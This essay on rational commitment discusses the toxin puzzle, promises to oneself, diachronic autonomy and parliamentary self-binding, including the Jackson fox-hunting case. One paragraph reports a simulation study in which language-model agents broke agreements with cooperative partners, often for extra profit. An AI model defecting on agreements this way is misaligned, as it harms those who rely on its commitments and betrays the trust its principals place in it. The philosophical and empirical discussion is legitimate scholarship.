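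Not reconsidering avoids the clash between plan and preference, because a person who doesn't reopen the question makes no new judgement to act against. If the woman offered the toxin never asks herself in the afternoon whether to drink it, she will drink it without taking any step she judged irrational. But Holton's argument for not reconsidering is strongest when the later judgement is likely to be worse than the earlier one. It is hard to apply to the toxin, because nothing distorts her judgement in the afternoon. She can weigh whether to drink as well then as at midnight, and the answer is easy. The same is true of the man at his front door.

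| | Drinks the toxin | Pays the driver | Stops after one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox view | No | No | No; never starts, if sophisticated |
| McClennen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gauthier | Yes | Yes | Yes in 1996, doubtful in 1997 |
| Bratman | No | No | Yes |
| Holton's approach | Only if the question stays closed | Only if the question stays closed | Yes |

The entries for the desert driver case apply each theory to a case its author may not have discussed, and they leave out any moral duty to pay.

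### Why an old plan should count for anything

Hinchman (2017) states the central objection as a question. If someone would drop an intention on reconsidering it, why doesn't their view at the time of action determine what is rational? Critics of resolute choice speak of the "dead hand of the past". The woman with the vial no longer needs the intention, and drinking will only make her ill.

Gauthier replies that she isn't deferring to the past. Her aim throughout is that her life go as well as possible, and people who deliberate in a way that lets them keep such commitments achieve that aim better than people who can't. He thinks an action is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it, even if it doesn't benefit her at the time. On the orthodox view, a rational person has to get around her own rationality to get the money.

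Levy points out that this kind of reply needs the principle that if it is rational to intend an act in the circumstances one expects, then it is rational to do it when those circumstances arrive. Levy thinks the principle fails here, because forming the intention earns a million dollars and drinking the toxin earns nothing, so the reason to intend to drink is not a reason to drink. Gauthier has therefore not ruled out Parfit's description, on which the intention is rational and the act isn't. Wapner (2024) runs into the same problem in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, where he builds a mathematical model to find the best course of action and then judges the action it yields to be irrational.

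Both sides agree about which kind of person ends up rich, but their disagreement over the word "rational" matters in practice because of step 4 of Kavka's argument. If nobody can intend what they believe to be irrational, a woman who accepts Parfit's description has to change her beliefs or her character before midnight, and Kavka's rules exclude most ways of doing that. If she accepts Gauthier's description instead, she only has to think the matter through.

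David Velleman has a more general objection, which Verbeek reports and develops. McClennen and Gauthier recommend their procedures because people who follow them do better. But choosing a procedure for its results already assumes some standard of rational choice, and the correct standard is what is in dispute. Verbeek concludes that a procedure's success is relevant to whether it is justified but can't settle the question, and that naive, sophisticated and resolute planning may each be acceptable in some circumstances.

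The objection from present preference is harder to answer for temptation than for the toxin. As *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* points out, Gauthier's farmers never change how they rank the outcomes, which gives a fixed standard for comparing ways of deliberating. The same is true of the woman and the vial. The viewer's ranking, however, changes halfway through the break. By the later ranking, the best plan for the whole break was to watch two episodes, so no single standard makes stopping after one the best policy. If the viewer does have a deeper, more stable standard, such as caring about the day's work, then that standard alone makes stopping rational, and a theory of resolve adds nothing.

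So Gauthier's argument is strongest in exactly the cases where Bratman would abandon the plan. Bratman can answer the charge that plans let the past control the present by appealing to a future self who will look back on the finished plan. This works for temptation, where the future self agrees with the original plan, but fails for the toxin, where the future self doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman has more recently moved away from the idea that rational people act against their present preferences, and suggests that there may be rational pressure to change those preferences to fit the plan.

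Hinchman's own answer is that an agent who commits herself expects her acting self to be "swept along" by a story in which the plan makes sense. This suits someone halfway through writing a book. It is less convincing for the toxin, because any prize money has been paid by 10 a.m. and little of the story is left when the time comes to drink.

### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

A plan can sometimes guide a later choice without opposing any preference. John Broome's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is the biblical Abraham, whom God commands to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The sign of incommensurability is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle which is better. For example, a parent might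 be unable to rank a six-day beach holiday with the children against a two-month painting course, and might still be unable to if the holiday were a day longer.

Abraham has three options. He can refuse to set out, which saves Isaac. He can set out and turn back at the foot of the mountain, which also saves Isaac but badly damages the trust between them. Or he can go through with the sacrifice. Turning back is plainly worse than never having set out, but neither is better or worse than the sacrifice. So Abraham may reasonably set out, and at the foot of the mountain he may reasonably turn back. These two reasonable choices leave him worse off than if he had never set out.

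He avoids this if he sticks to whichever choice he makes first, in line with the general pressure to keep plans that Bratman describes. This restriction rules out only setting out and then turning back. It leaves open whether he obeys or refuses at the start, and if he refuses, it requires nothing further of him.

At the foot of the mountain he doesn't prefer to turn back, so keeping the plan doesn't go against his preferences, and the objection from present preference doesn't apply. A weaker version of the objection survives, because once he has set out he can no longer refuse to go, and continuing can't restore that option. Many readers will also feel that a father in his position should turn back whatever he decided earlier. Readers who feel this don't really accept that the options are incommensurable, and without that assumption he has a better option to choose.

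### How much a resolution covers

None of these theories requires anyone to carry out every intention whatever happens. In Verbeek's account, McClennen's plan specifies choices only at the points someone can reach by following it, so it is narrower than a policy, which also specifies choices at the other points. Verbeek adds that the demand to carry on as planned is plausible only if no unforeseen information arrives in the meantime. If the woman learns at noon that the toxin is lethal, resolute choice does not require her to drink it.

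Gauthier's boundary depends on how things turn out. If the bank holding the million collapsed before she was due to drink, drinking would leave her $10,000 worse off than if she had never agreed, so she would not have to drink. He also allows that people may reasonably change their minds when the situation differs from what they expected or when their values change. Bratman draws the boundary between changes of plan that the agent will regret and those she won't. On Holton's approach, people may reconsider when the circumstances turn out to be importantly different, but not merely because the temptation they had prepared for has arrived.

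Piper notes that McClennen leaves room for an agent to consider what she *would* have resolved had she thought about it. Counting such hypothetical resolutions would greatly extend the reach of resolute choice. Suppose the man in the desert is unconscious, and the driver takes him home because she judges that he is the sort of person who would pay. He has adopted no plan, so ordinary resolute choice gives him no reason to pay. If hypothetical resolutions count, he owes her the money, and he is also bound by countless other resolutions he never made. Updateless agents, who choose every act from their starting beliefs, take this idea much further.

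Someone could also adopt the total version deliberately and vow to carry out every resolution regardless of the consequences. The vow is consistent as long as the resolutions don't conflict, and it would sometimes benefit the person who made it. A farmer who had taken it could give his neighbour the unconditional assurance he needs, and a ruler could make apocalyptic threats and be believed. But the farmer would have to help even when it left him with nothing, and the ruler would have to carry out the threat if it failed to deter. Gauthier considers returning to his older, stricter rule to gain these advantages but decides against it. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that people who follow it do best as judged from every point in time. People who can drop a plan once it turns out badly are unable to make some commitments that would have helped them, but without that freedom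 they may have to carry a plan through to disaster.

Other people can also take advantage of someone who never reconsiders. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, treat a contract as a constraint that allows some policies and forbids others. Each party then follows the most profitable policy the contract allows. They argue that, under resolute choice, it is rational to commit to complying, because otherwise nobody would agree to the contract. This is the hitchhiker's argument applied to business. But the other side can exploit a party who complies unconditionally by taking the benefits and not performing. They therefore propose a conditional complier, who keeps the contract until it observes a breach and from then on does whatever serves it best against an exploiter.

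In a simulated catering business, a customer and a supplier negotiated a contract and then carried it out over several weeks of changing prices and spoiled stock. The language-model agents tested in this simulation broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, often for extra profit when the terms were easy to meet. Direct instructions or institutional incentives against defecting reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents then earned significantly less.

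The hitchhiker's position differs from that of these agents because the driver can see whether he means to pay, so he has to become someone who will. If she couldn't, a purely self-interested man would do best to look trustworthy and keep the money, as Parfit points out. The case for binding oneself by resolution alone therefore depends on how well others can read one's intentions. Unlike the woman with the vial, most people who sign a contract don't face a perfect scanner.

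## A promise to oneself

Unlike a contract, a promise to oneself has no other party who can complain if it is broken. Suppose a novelist promises herself that she will write every morning for a year. One cold morning, she would rather stay in bed. She reasons that whoever receives a promise can cancel it, and that she received this one, so she cancels it and goes back to sleep.

It is hard to say whether the novelist has broken a promise. Many people think of resolutions as promises to oneself, as Liberman (2016) observes in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, and several philosophers agree in passing. Others deny that such promises exist, because the novelist's excuse seems to work every time.

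### The release argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* credits the modern version of this argument to Marcus Singer, who published it in 1959. Applied to the novelist, it has three premises:

1. If she has a duty to herself to write, she has a right against herself that she write.
2. Anyone who has a right can give it up, which releases the other person from the duty.
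3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.

The first two premises imply that the novelist could release herself, and the third implies that she couldn't. Singer concludes that she never had the duty.

The third premise rests on the idea that a duty doesn't bind people if they can release themselves from it whenever they like. Thomas Hobbes made the point in 1651 about a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him. "He is free, that can be free when he will," Hobbes wrote, concluding that someone bound only to himself is not bound. Kant saw the same difficulty but still defended duties to oneself.

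Singer thinks "I promise myself" is a figure of speech that expresses determination. On his view, the novelist has changed her mind, perhaps foolishly, but has wronged nobody. Anita Allen asks why we should assume that people who talk this way don't mean what they say. Connie Rosati thinks they are staking their authority over themselves to make backing out harder. Her account explains why people make such promises, but Singer could accept it and still deny that the promises create a duty.

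In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab takes the charge that a duty doesn't bind to mean that the duty gives no reason to do the act. Daniel Muñoz illustrates this with a sovereign who has banned littering. The ban gives him a reason not to litter while it is in force, but he can avoid breaking it just as well by repealing it first. In the same way, the promise gives the novelist a reason not to sleep in *without cancelling* the promise, and she can cancel it in about a second.

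If this argument is sound, a promise to write only tomorrow fails just as completely as a promise to write every morning for life. Partial commitment by self-promise would then be as impossible as total commitment, and there would be no boundary to draw between them. She can't fix this by adding "and I will never cancel this promise", because she can cancel that promise to herself too.

The argument leaves her other ways of binding herself. She can resolve to write, or lock her phone away at night. She can also promise her sister that she will write, and then only her sister can cancel the promise.

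### Who may cancel, and when

G. A. Cohen replies that being able to free yourself from an obligation is different from having done it. A lawmaker whose law applies to himself has to obey it until he repeals it. On this view, the novelist breaks her promise if she sleeps in without cancelling it first. The promise does give her a duty, but it won't get her out of bed, because she can cancel it and sleep in without breaking it.

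Muñoz thinks that even this separate step is unnecessary. People who choose to hit themselves on the head consent to the blow by choosing it, and the novelist likewise releases herself by choosing to stay in bed. He calls such rights "finkish" and compares them to a fragile glass that turns to stone whenever something is about to strike it. Paul Schofield answers that he sees no reason to count the corresponding duties as duties. A reply to Singer can help the novelist only if it makes it harder for her to release herself.

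Schofield asks when someone who has promised herself to write in February could release herself from the promise. In December she will want a finished draft, and from that later point of view she could fairly demand that she write in February, so she owes the writing to her December self. She can't waive the demand in February, because she doesn't yet have the point of view it comes from.

Schaab raises three difficulties for this account. First, by December the February mornings are over, so a release would come too late, and in effect nobody can cancel the promise. Second, the account seems to forbid sensible trade-offs. A patient may agree to a painful operation next month to avoid more pain later, but a surgeon may not operate on one person to spare several others smaller pains. If people's later selves have claims like those of other people, it is unclear why the patient's choice is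 allowed. Third, the later demand may depend on the earlier choice. If writing every morning would make the novelist so tired of the book that she no longer cared about it by December, she would have the December complaint only if she had slept in.

Schaab's own proposal is that the role in which a person owes herself something limits the reasons that can release her from it. The novelist owes the writing to herself as a writer, so only considerations that matter to her as a writer can cancel the duty. Wanting to stay in a warm bed doesn't count, but discovering that the draft needs a month's rest might. Yuliya Kanygina instead looks at how the person decides. She compares a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug in a fit of bravado with a leading scientist who does the same after concluding that the possible breakthrough is worth the risk. Only the scientist releases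 herself from the duty not to harm herself, because she, unlike the student, acts on commitments that she endorses on reflection.

Here is how these views apply to the novelist if she stays in bed one morning, and if she decides, after weeks of thought, to give up her mornings to nurse her father.

| View | Stays in bed because it is cold | Stops in order to nurse her father |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | There was no promise to break | There was no promise to break |
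| Cohen | Broken, unless she cancels first | Released once she cancels |
| Muñoz | Released by the choice itself | Released by the choice itself |
| Schofield | Broken, if she could later fairly demand the writing | Depends on what she could later fairly demand |
| Schaab | Broken | Released only if she can also accept it as a writer |
| Kanygina | Broken | Released |

Schofield objects that a person who can release herself is like a prisoner with the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab replies that on these stricter accounts the keys are hard to use, and that a prisoner with keys still can't move her hands freely until she uses them. Muñoz offers a useful comparison, although he draws the opposite lesson from it. A man has promised to collect a friend from the airport, and he knows that the friend will let him off if he asks. If he doesn't ask and doesn't turn up, he has broken his promise.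 A power of release is therefore compatible with a real duty, as long as getting released is a separate step from doing what the duty forbids.

Kanygina's account works rather like the release condition at Ulysses' mast, except that the novelist has no crew to check whether she has met it. At six on a cold morning, she can easily mistake an excuse for careful reflection. The account defines a valid release, but it can't guarantee that she will recognise one.

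These replies defend partial commitment by limiting when a person can release herself from a promise to herself. The novelist's promise binds her on mornings when she is merely cold, but she may stop if she has a good enough reason and has thought it through. None of the replies gives her a way to make a promise that no later decision could cancel. Kantians do believe in duties to oneself that nobody can waive, such as self-respect, but they derive these duties from what a person is, so she can't create one by deciding on New Year's Eve to write every morning.

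### Following an old decision

Now suppose the promise holds, and she gets up in February and writes. She may seem to be taking orders from her December self. But if she instead decides afresh each morning whether to write, her decision on New Year's Eve settled nothing. Velleman's problem of diachronic autonomy, or self-government over time, is to explain how she can decide for her later self without losing control of that self or turning it into a "passive instrument".

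His solution is that the decision must give the later self a reason to carry it out. Sarah Paul suggests a possible reason: every time the novelist abandons a decision, she gets evidence that her decisions don't determine what she does, which makes it harder to rely on them when she needs to.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, object that this gets her motive wrong. She decided to write because she wanted to finish her novel, but on Paul's account she now writes partly to preserve her power of decision. Giving people a reason also doesn't guarantee that they act freely. A robber who says "your money or your life" gives his victim an excellent reason to hand over a wallet, but the victim doesn't do so freely.

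Luca Ferrero offers a different kind of reason, one not to reconsider. It applies when the earlier self was at least as well placed to think the matter through and the later self would probably reach the same conclusion under equally good conditions. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that this turns a past decision into something like expert advice, and that the conditions are often not met. Someone who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch will know better at noon what she feels like eating, but she still acts freely if she buys the burrito then without reconsidering.

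They themselves see no puzzle, because the person who decides is the person who acts. If the novelist intended to write, wrote, and wrote because she intended to, she acted autonomously, whether she started a second later or two months later. The supposed problem, they argue, depends on two incompatible assumptions. The person must last through time to form an intention for herself to carry out later, but her earlier self must be someone else for carrying it out to look like manipulation.

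People protect old decisions from temptation by refusing to reconsider them, but they can protect new decisions the same way. Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe someone who jumps into a cold pool after a dropped wedding ring and keeps chanting "must get the ring" to avoid weighing the discomfort. The diver made that choice on the spot, so refusing to reconsider doesn't show that old decisions are special.

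This answer works for a novelist who gets up without second thoughts. But if she has concluded by February that the novel is worthless and writes anyway, Nefsky and Tenenbaum would not call her autonomous. They argue that people who follow through on their decisions aren't servile, but they don't give anyone who has changed her mind a reason to continue.

Their answer also fits awkwardly with Schofield's. He answers the release argument by separating a person's points of view over time, while they dissolve the problem of autonomy by insisting that she is one agent throughout. Strictly speaking, the two are compatible, because Schofield agrees that a single person occupies all the points of view. But the more the December self resembles another person with a veto, the more the February self looks like her servant. Kanygina's account avoids this difficulty because it limits release by how well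 the person decides, which doesn't require more than one self.

Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, describes the relation between deciding and acting as mutual trust between an earlier and a later self. On New Year's Eve the novelist trusts her later self to reconsider only when that would be reasonable. In February, when she writes without reconsidering, she trusts the self who decided. She needn't be acting blindly, since she considered the reasons when she decided.

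Hinchman tests this idea on a variant of the toxin puzzle. The woman with the vial also has an important lecture to prepare, and thinking again about whether to drink would be worse for her than a day's illness. She can expect to regret reopening the question but not leaving it closed, which satisfies Bratman's no-regret condition. Hinchman argues that she still can't form the intention. She would be reasonable in leaving the question closed, but that doesn't make it reasonable to *drink*. The trust has to rest on reasons for the act itself, as the novelist's trust does, since the writing is worth doing.

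Trust of this kind leaves some decisions to the later self. The novelist must expect her decision to guide her if things turn out as she foresaw, but she can allow that something unforeseen may give her good reason to reconsider. If she settled every later choice in advance, including whether to reconsider, she would not be trusting her later self's judgement, because it would have nothing left to decide.

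### When every choice is already settled

Suppose the novelist settles every act for the rest of her life. A critic could say that she now has nothing to deliberate about, and that someone who can't deliberate isn't an agent. Isaac Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" seems to support this. If people can't both know what they will do and deliberate about it, then someone who knows everything she will do can't deliberate at all.

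White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, explains one argument for the slogan, which comes from Wolfgang Spohn and Levi. A woman wonders whether to get up, and judges that she will probably stay in bed. That probability is no reason to stay in bed, and it can't be a reason to get up either, because if it led her to get up, staying in bed would no longer be probable and the reason would disappear. White points out that this applies only to the choice she is making now. On Friday she can predict that she will sleep in after Saturday's party, and plan around it.

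Spohn and Levi have another argument, about betting. *Does Practical deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* explains that they connect a person's probabilities to the bets she would accept. But if someone offers the novelist a bet that she will write tomorrow, she can win it by writing. Her answer therefore depends on how much she wants the money and the morning in bed, and is little evidence of how likely she thinks she is to write. Wlodek Rabinowicz criticised both arguments in that paper, and Levi defended his thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Alan Hájek later attacked the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). According to Vavova, Hájek thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has only bad arguments in its favour.

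Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, defends a narrower claim with two conditions. The prediction must rest on something other than the person's own deliberation, such as a brain scan or an oracle, so "I will write, because I have decided to" doesn't count. The person must also be certain of the prediction. A woman who knows from experience that she usually sleeps in still has reason to think about getting up, because this might be the morning when thinking helps.

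Suppose, then, that a perfect scan tells a perfectly rational novelist that tomorrow she will decide to write, and will write. Baker's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. She is certain that she will write, and she can't choose to give up that certainty.
2. A perfectly rational person can't decide on one thing while remaining certain that she will do another.
3. So she can't decide to stay in bed.
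4. If she can't decide to stay in bed, staying in bed is not in her power.

She therefore has to treat writing as inevitable, so deliberating about it would be pointless. Baker is arguing against theories that explain what people ought to do in terms of what a perfectly rational, all-knowing version of them would choose. If the argument works, that all-knowing version could never deliberate about anything.

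Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that whether a decision is pointless depends on whether it makes a difference, not on how certain the outcome is. Someone may have a genetic condition with a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal and be unable to do anything about it. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in making a decision about it. Someone else may be certain that she will marry her partner, even though the marriage depends on her deciding to.

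Hieronymi also imagines a person who pays neuroscientists to ensure that she decides to take a walk at 7:30 every morning. Before 7:30 she sees the dreary weather and decides to stay on the couch, still confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes. In a more realistic case, a woman believes her best friend's prediction that she will adopt a child, although she hasn't decided to. As she slowly comes to see the reasons for adopting, she becomes more confident that her friend was right.

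The adoption case shows that someone can deliberate while believing a confident prediction. It is less effective against Baker's argument, because friends can be wrong, and a woman whose reasons began to favor the other choice would stop believing her friends, whereas Baker's novelist can't stop believing the scan. The walker is closer to Baker's case, but she hardly deliberates at 7:30. It therefore remains doubtful whether unshakeable certainty leaves room for weighing reasons.

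Even if Baker is right, the argument does not show that total commitment is contradictory. Baker considers someone who begins uncertain, plans one future choice after another until she has covered every decision in her life, and only then becomes all-knowing. Baker accepts that this person has deliberated, but objects that she made her choices before she had the knowledge, which then prevents her from changing her mind. The novelist who settles her whole life is not all-knowing. She knows what she will do because she has decided it, and Baker's first proviso exempts knowledge of that kind.

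Total commitment would end her deliberation only if she were sure to carry out the plan. If people can still break their decisions, as Verbeek holds, she can ask each morning whether to break hers.

Whether the novelist would remain an agent depends on what agency requires. Baker holds that a perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something. On a view Baker draws from Peter Railton, conscious deliberation is a failsafe that corrects people's unreflective habits when they go wrong, so someone could act rationally for years without using it. On Nefsky and Tenenbaum's account, the novelist also acts autonomously every morning, because she is carrying out her own intentions. But she would have given up the failsafe, so she would keep repeating any mistake in the plan.

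## A parliament that tries to bind every later parliament

The novelist had no way to make herself a promise she could never cancel. Parliaments have tried to make such promises by statute. A majority that worries a later one will repeal its law adds a clause saying that nobody may ever repeal it.

In Britain the usual view is that a clause that tries to bind later parliaments has no effect. In *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, Ekins states the doctrine as a freedom to enact any law, except that Parliament may not bind its successors. The exception looks odd in a doctrine of unlimited power because it means there is a law Parliament can't make, but without it Parliament could make a law that reduces its own power.

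### The paradox of omnipotence

The philosopher J. L. Mackie came to this problem through theology. In *Evil and Omnipotence*, Mackie (1955) attacked the idea that God made human wills so free that even God can't control them. He asked whether an all-powerful being can make something that it can't afterwards control. If it can, there is something it can't do once it has made the thing, and if it can't, there is already something it can't do. Mackie doesn't think the question can be dismissed as nonsense, because a human mechanic can build a machine he can't control, so the trouble must lie in the idea of being all-powerful.

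He then asks whether Parliament could likewise forbid every future parliament to nationalise the banks, and also forbid the repeal of that law. If so, Parliament stops being sovereign once it passes the law. If not, it isn't sovereign now, since there is an intelligible law it cannot pass.

Mackie's solution is to separate two kinds of law. Some laws govern what people and organisations do, such as a ban on private banks. Others govern lawmaking itself, such as a ban on banning private banks. A parliament could have unlimited authority over conduct, over lawmaking, or over both. But if today's parliament has unlimited authority over lawmaking, it can take away later parliaments' authority over conduct. So we cannot consistently say that today's parliament has unlimited authority over lawmaking and that every parliament will always have unlimited authority over conduct.

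If today's parliament had the power to bind its successors but never used it, every later parliament would still have full authority over conduct. Mackie's argument rules out a guarantee that they will have that authority.

### Continuing and self-embracing power

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, drew a similar distinction in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A legislature with continuing power can always make or repeal any law, so it can't reduce the power of later legislatures. A legislature with self-embracing power can make any law, including one that permanently limits its own power. Hart compares them to two ideas of an omnipotent God, one who always has the same powers and one who can destroy his own omnipotence.

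| | Continuing power | Self-embracing power |
|---|---|---|
| Can repeal any earlier law | Always | Until it gives this up |
| Can pass a law that no successor can repeal | No | Yes |
| Will still be unlimited in a century | Yes | Only if nobody has used it against itself |

Hart thought that which power a parliament has is a question of fact. The answer depends on the rule that judges and other officials accept when they decide what counts as law. He rejected the older view that continuing power is a logical necessity because a supreme lawmaker must be free from its own past laws. In Britain, he thought, officials clearly accepted continuing power. A clause forbidding repeal for ever would therefore fail there, but it might succeed in a country where officials accepted a different rule.

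In *Self-Application*, a chapter of his 1990 book on the subject, Peter Suber points out that a self-embracing power can turn itself into a continuing one, but a continuing power can't make itself self-embracing, because that would end the limit that keeps it continuing. Suber also finds the distinction in older disputes about freedom. Pliny the Elder thought mortals freer than the gods because mortals can kill themselves, while John Stuart Mill denied that freedom includes being allowed to give it up.

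A. V. Dicey, whose textbook gave the standard account of the British Parliament's power, believed that Parliament could abdicate but, as *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) notes, only by giving up all its power. This seems to reverse the idea of partial commitment, but abdicating is different from binding. A Parliament that abdicates settles who will decide without limiting what they decide. If it dissolved itself for good and left its powers to the Manchester city council, to use an example of Hart's, the council could then do as it pleased.

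Hart uses the example to show how hard it is to stop at Dicey's position. If Parliament can transfer all its powers to Manchester, perhaps it can transfer its powers on one subject to a new body made up of itself and somebody else. It could then fix a minimum wage for engineers and require the Engineers' Union to consent to any later bill about their pay, including a bill to remove the requirement. Lawyers call this a change in the "manner and form" of lawmaking. Every subject remains open to legislation in theory, but if the union always refuses, the effect is much the same as fixing the wage for ever. Hart thought that lawyers would find each step a little less convincing than the one before, and that the existing rules gave no clearly right answer about where to stop.

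### A clause that governs its own amendment

Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, thought the difficulty went deeper than limits on later parliaments. Most constitutions contain a clause saying how to amend them, and Ross argued that such a clause can't authorise its own replacement. Suppose, to fill in his puzzle with an example, that the existing clause requires three-quarters of the states to approve any amendment, and that reformers want a referendum instead. In Suber's reconstruction, the reasoning that makes the change lawful looks like this:

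1. An amendment becomes law if, and only if, three-quarters of the states approve it.
2. Three-quarters of the states have approved an amendment to the rule in step 1.
3. So the new rule is law: an amendment becomes law if, and only if, voters approve it in a referendum.

Step 3 contradicts step 1. A valid argument can't lead from consistent premises to a conclusion that contradicts one of them, so Ross held that the old clause can't give the new one its authority.

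This matters beyond constitutional law because a total commitment has to settle whether and how the agent may revise it. If Ross is right, a rule that lets the agent change that rule itself is incoherent, so an agent that wants to commit totally must keep whatever rule it adopts first.

Most people reply that the two clauses apply at different times. Hart himself replied that officials use the old procedure until they have replaced it, and the new one after that. Suber's *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox* explains Ross's two answers. First, repealing the old clause stops the two from being in force together, but they still contradict each other as propositions, and the argument needs both. Second, if the old clause has lapsed, it is unclear how it can still support the new one. For example, if a legislature repeals the statute that set up a court, the court is usually abolished too.

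Ross accepted that countries amend their amending clauses. He concluded that a hidden rule above the constitution must make this possible. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. In Ross's theory, nobody can change the hidden rule, so every legal system has one permanently fixed rule at the top, written or not.

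Suber's main reply, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, is that legislation isn't deduction. He argues that treating it as deduction has absurd results. A deduction only draws out what its premises already contain, so no parliament could ever make new law. Every law would also need an earlier law to support it, and since no country's legal history goes back for ever, there would be no law at all. Suber instead traces the authority of law to the people's acceptance and the practice of officials. Similarly, he says, the parties to a contract can agree to strike out a clause saying that they may never revoke the contract, because their agreement gave the clause its force.

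Suber also notes that, when he wrote, 47 of the 50 U.S. states had changed the amending clauses in their constitutions. No court had struck down such a change as contradictory, and he found nobody apart from Ross who had raised the objection. He concludes that the contradiction is real but that a legal system can function despite it.

That may concede too much to Ross. The contradiction depends on step 1 holding without any time limit. If step 1 instead makes the states' approval necessary *until an amendment made in this way provides otherwise*, and each step is dated, the conclusion no longer contradicts it. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* similarly argues that a self-referring clause brings time into the law, which elementary logic cannot express. Suber himself expects a properly worked-out logic of dated rules to succeed, although he thinks Ross could still ask how a repealed clause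 can support its successor. An everyday case suggests that it can, since a chairwoman's appointment of her replacement still stands after she leaves.

### Binding everything can happen only once

Part of the argument about sovereignty applies to any agent that makes choices at a series of times. Here, an agent binds a later choice when it reduces the options for that choice from two or more to one. Suppose that at time 1 an agent binds every later choice.

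1. After time 1, every later menu has exactly one option, including any menu that would have let the agent revise the commitment.
2. To bind a choice at time 2, the agent needs a later menu with at least two options.
3. There are none left, so at time 2 the agent can bind nothing.
4. If it does manage to bind something at time 2, some later menu still had two options, and it didn't bind its whole future at time 1.

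Therefore no agent can follow the instruction "always bind your whole future" at two different times. This is true of both people and institutions, however rational or strong-willed they are.

An invented parliament shows how partial binding differs from total binding. It meets three times, and each session decides whether the state may own banks and whether people may hunt foxes. Each session has 2 × 2 = 4 options, so the two sessions after the first can go 4 × 4 = 16 ways.

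| What the first session binds | Futures left open | What the second session can still bind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | Banks and hunting in the third session |
| Banks, for the next session only | 2 × 4 = 8 | Banks and hunting in the third session |
| Banks, for good | 2 × 2 = 4 | Hunting in the third session |
| Everything | 1 | Nothing |

A parliament that binds only the next session's policy on banks can go on doing so for as long as it exists. Permanent bindings, however small, accumulate. If the first session settles banks for good and the second settles hunting for good, the third has nothing left to decide, even though neither session bound everything at once. An agent that wants to keep the power to bind itself has to let its commitments lapse or permanently exempt some matters from them.

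The result depends on what counts as binding. An agent that plans its whole future but remains free to reconsider doesn't change its later menus, so it can make a new complete plan every day. The result does cover complete policies that respond to news, provided the agent can't revise them. "Allow hunting if foxes kill more than a thousand lambs, otherwise ban it" leaves one option in each situation, just as a flat ban does. The second session could pass the first session's total law again, word for word, if that law told it to, but doing so would settle nothing.

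An agent can still bind its whole future once without contradiction. Every later menu may be full at time 1 and have only one option at time 2, since the two are never true at the same moment. After that, the agent has no options left to remove. Hart says of self-embracing omnipotence that an agent can enjoy its exercise only once. A claim to have this power afresh every evening, like that of the man in the first section, is contradictory.

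A further obstacle in law is that total binding might not last. Suber argues that if a law's authority comes from acceptance, no parliament can make a law permanent by its own efforts, because a later generation may stop accepting it and there is no legal means of preventing that. People might obey an "unchangeable" law for a thousand years, but only if each generation kept accepting it. This is a failure of execution. No parliament has a mechanism that would reliably enforce a law whatever people came to think, but the problem would disappear if one did.

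### What British courts and governments have done

A dispute about fox-hunting brought several of these questions before British judges. Until 1911 every Act needed the consent of both the elected House of Commons and the House of Lords, whose members had mostly inherited their seats. In 1909 the Lords rejected the government's budget by 350 votes to 75, and two general elections followed. Both Houses then passed the Parliament Act 1911, which allowed most bills to become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passed them in three successive sessions over at least two years. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to pass a second Parliament Act, which shortened the procedure itself to two sessions over at least one year. The Hunting Act 2004 became law under the shortened procedure, and supporters of hunting asked the courts to declare both it and the 1949 Act invalid.

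The case reached a committee of judges in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. In *Jackson and others (Appellants) v. Her Majesty's Attorney General (Respondent)* (2005), the hunters' lawyer, Sir Sydney Kentridge, argued that the 1911 Act had only delegated a power to the Commons. He said a body with delegated power can't remove or weaken the conditions on that power unless the original Act expressly allows it. The courts therefore faced an actual case of an amending rule applied to itself, although Kentridge based his objection on statutory interpretation, not Ross's logic.

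The Act's history didn't support his argument. In 1910 some MPs tried to exempt bills about the Lords' powers from the new procedure, but the Commons voted them down by a large majority. In private talks that same year, which later collapsed, the Liberals were willing to exempt the Act that would put a deal into law. Such an exemption would have stopped the Commons from using the procedure to change the procedure, but the Act that passed didn't contain one. In *Regina on the Application of Jackson and others v HM Attorney General*, the Court of Appeal consulted the old debates and found that Parliament had understood that the Act could be used to amend itself. The nine judges in the House of Lords also rejected the challenge, and the hunting ban stood.

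The Commons can't use the 1911 Act's procedure to extend a parliament beyond five years. Lord Bingham thought the Commons could use the procedure once to delete this exception and then again to postpone an election. Lord Nicholls and several other judges thought the Act must also rule out this two-step route, because otherwise the exception would be worthless. If they are right, a limit can implicitly prevent its own removal.

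Some of the judges went further than the case required. Lord Hope said that Parliament's freedom to legislate was no longer unqualified. Baroness Hale suggested that if Parliament can redefine itself downwards, by doing without the Lords, it may also be able to redefine itself upwards, by requiring a special majority or a referendum for certain laws. Her suggestion is very close to Hart's argument about the engineers. Such remarks don't bind later courts, though, and Hart's question remains open.

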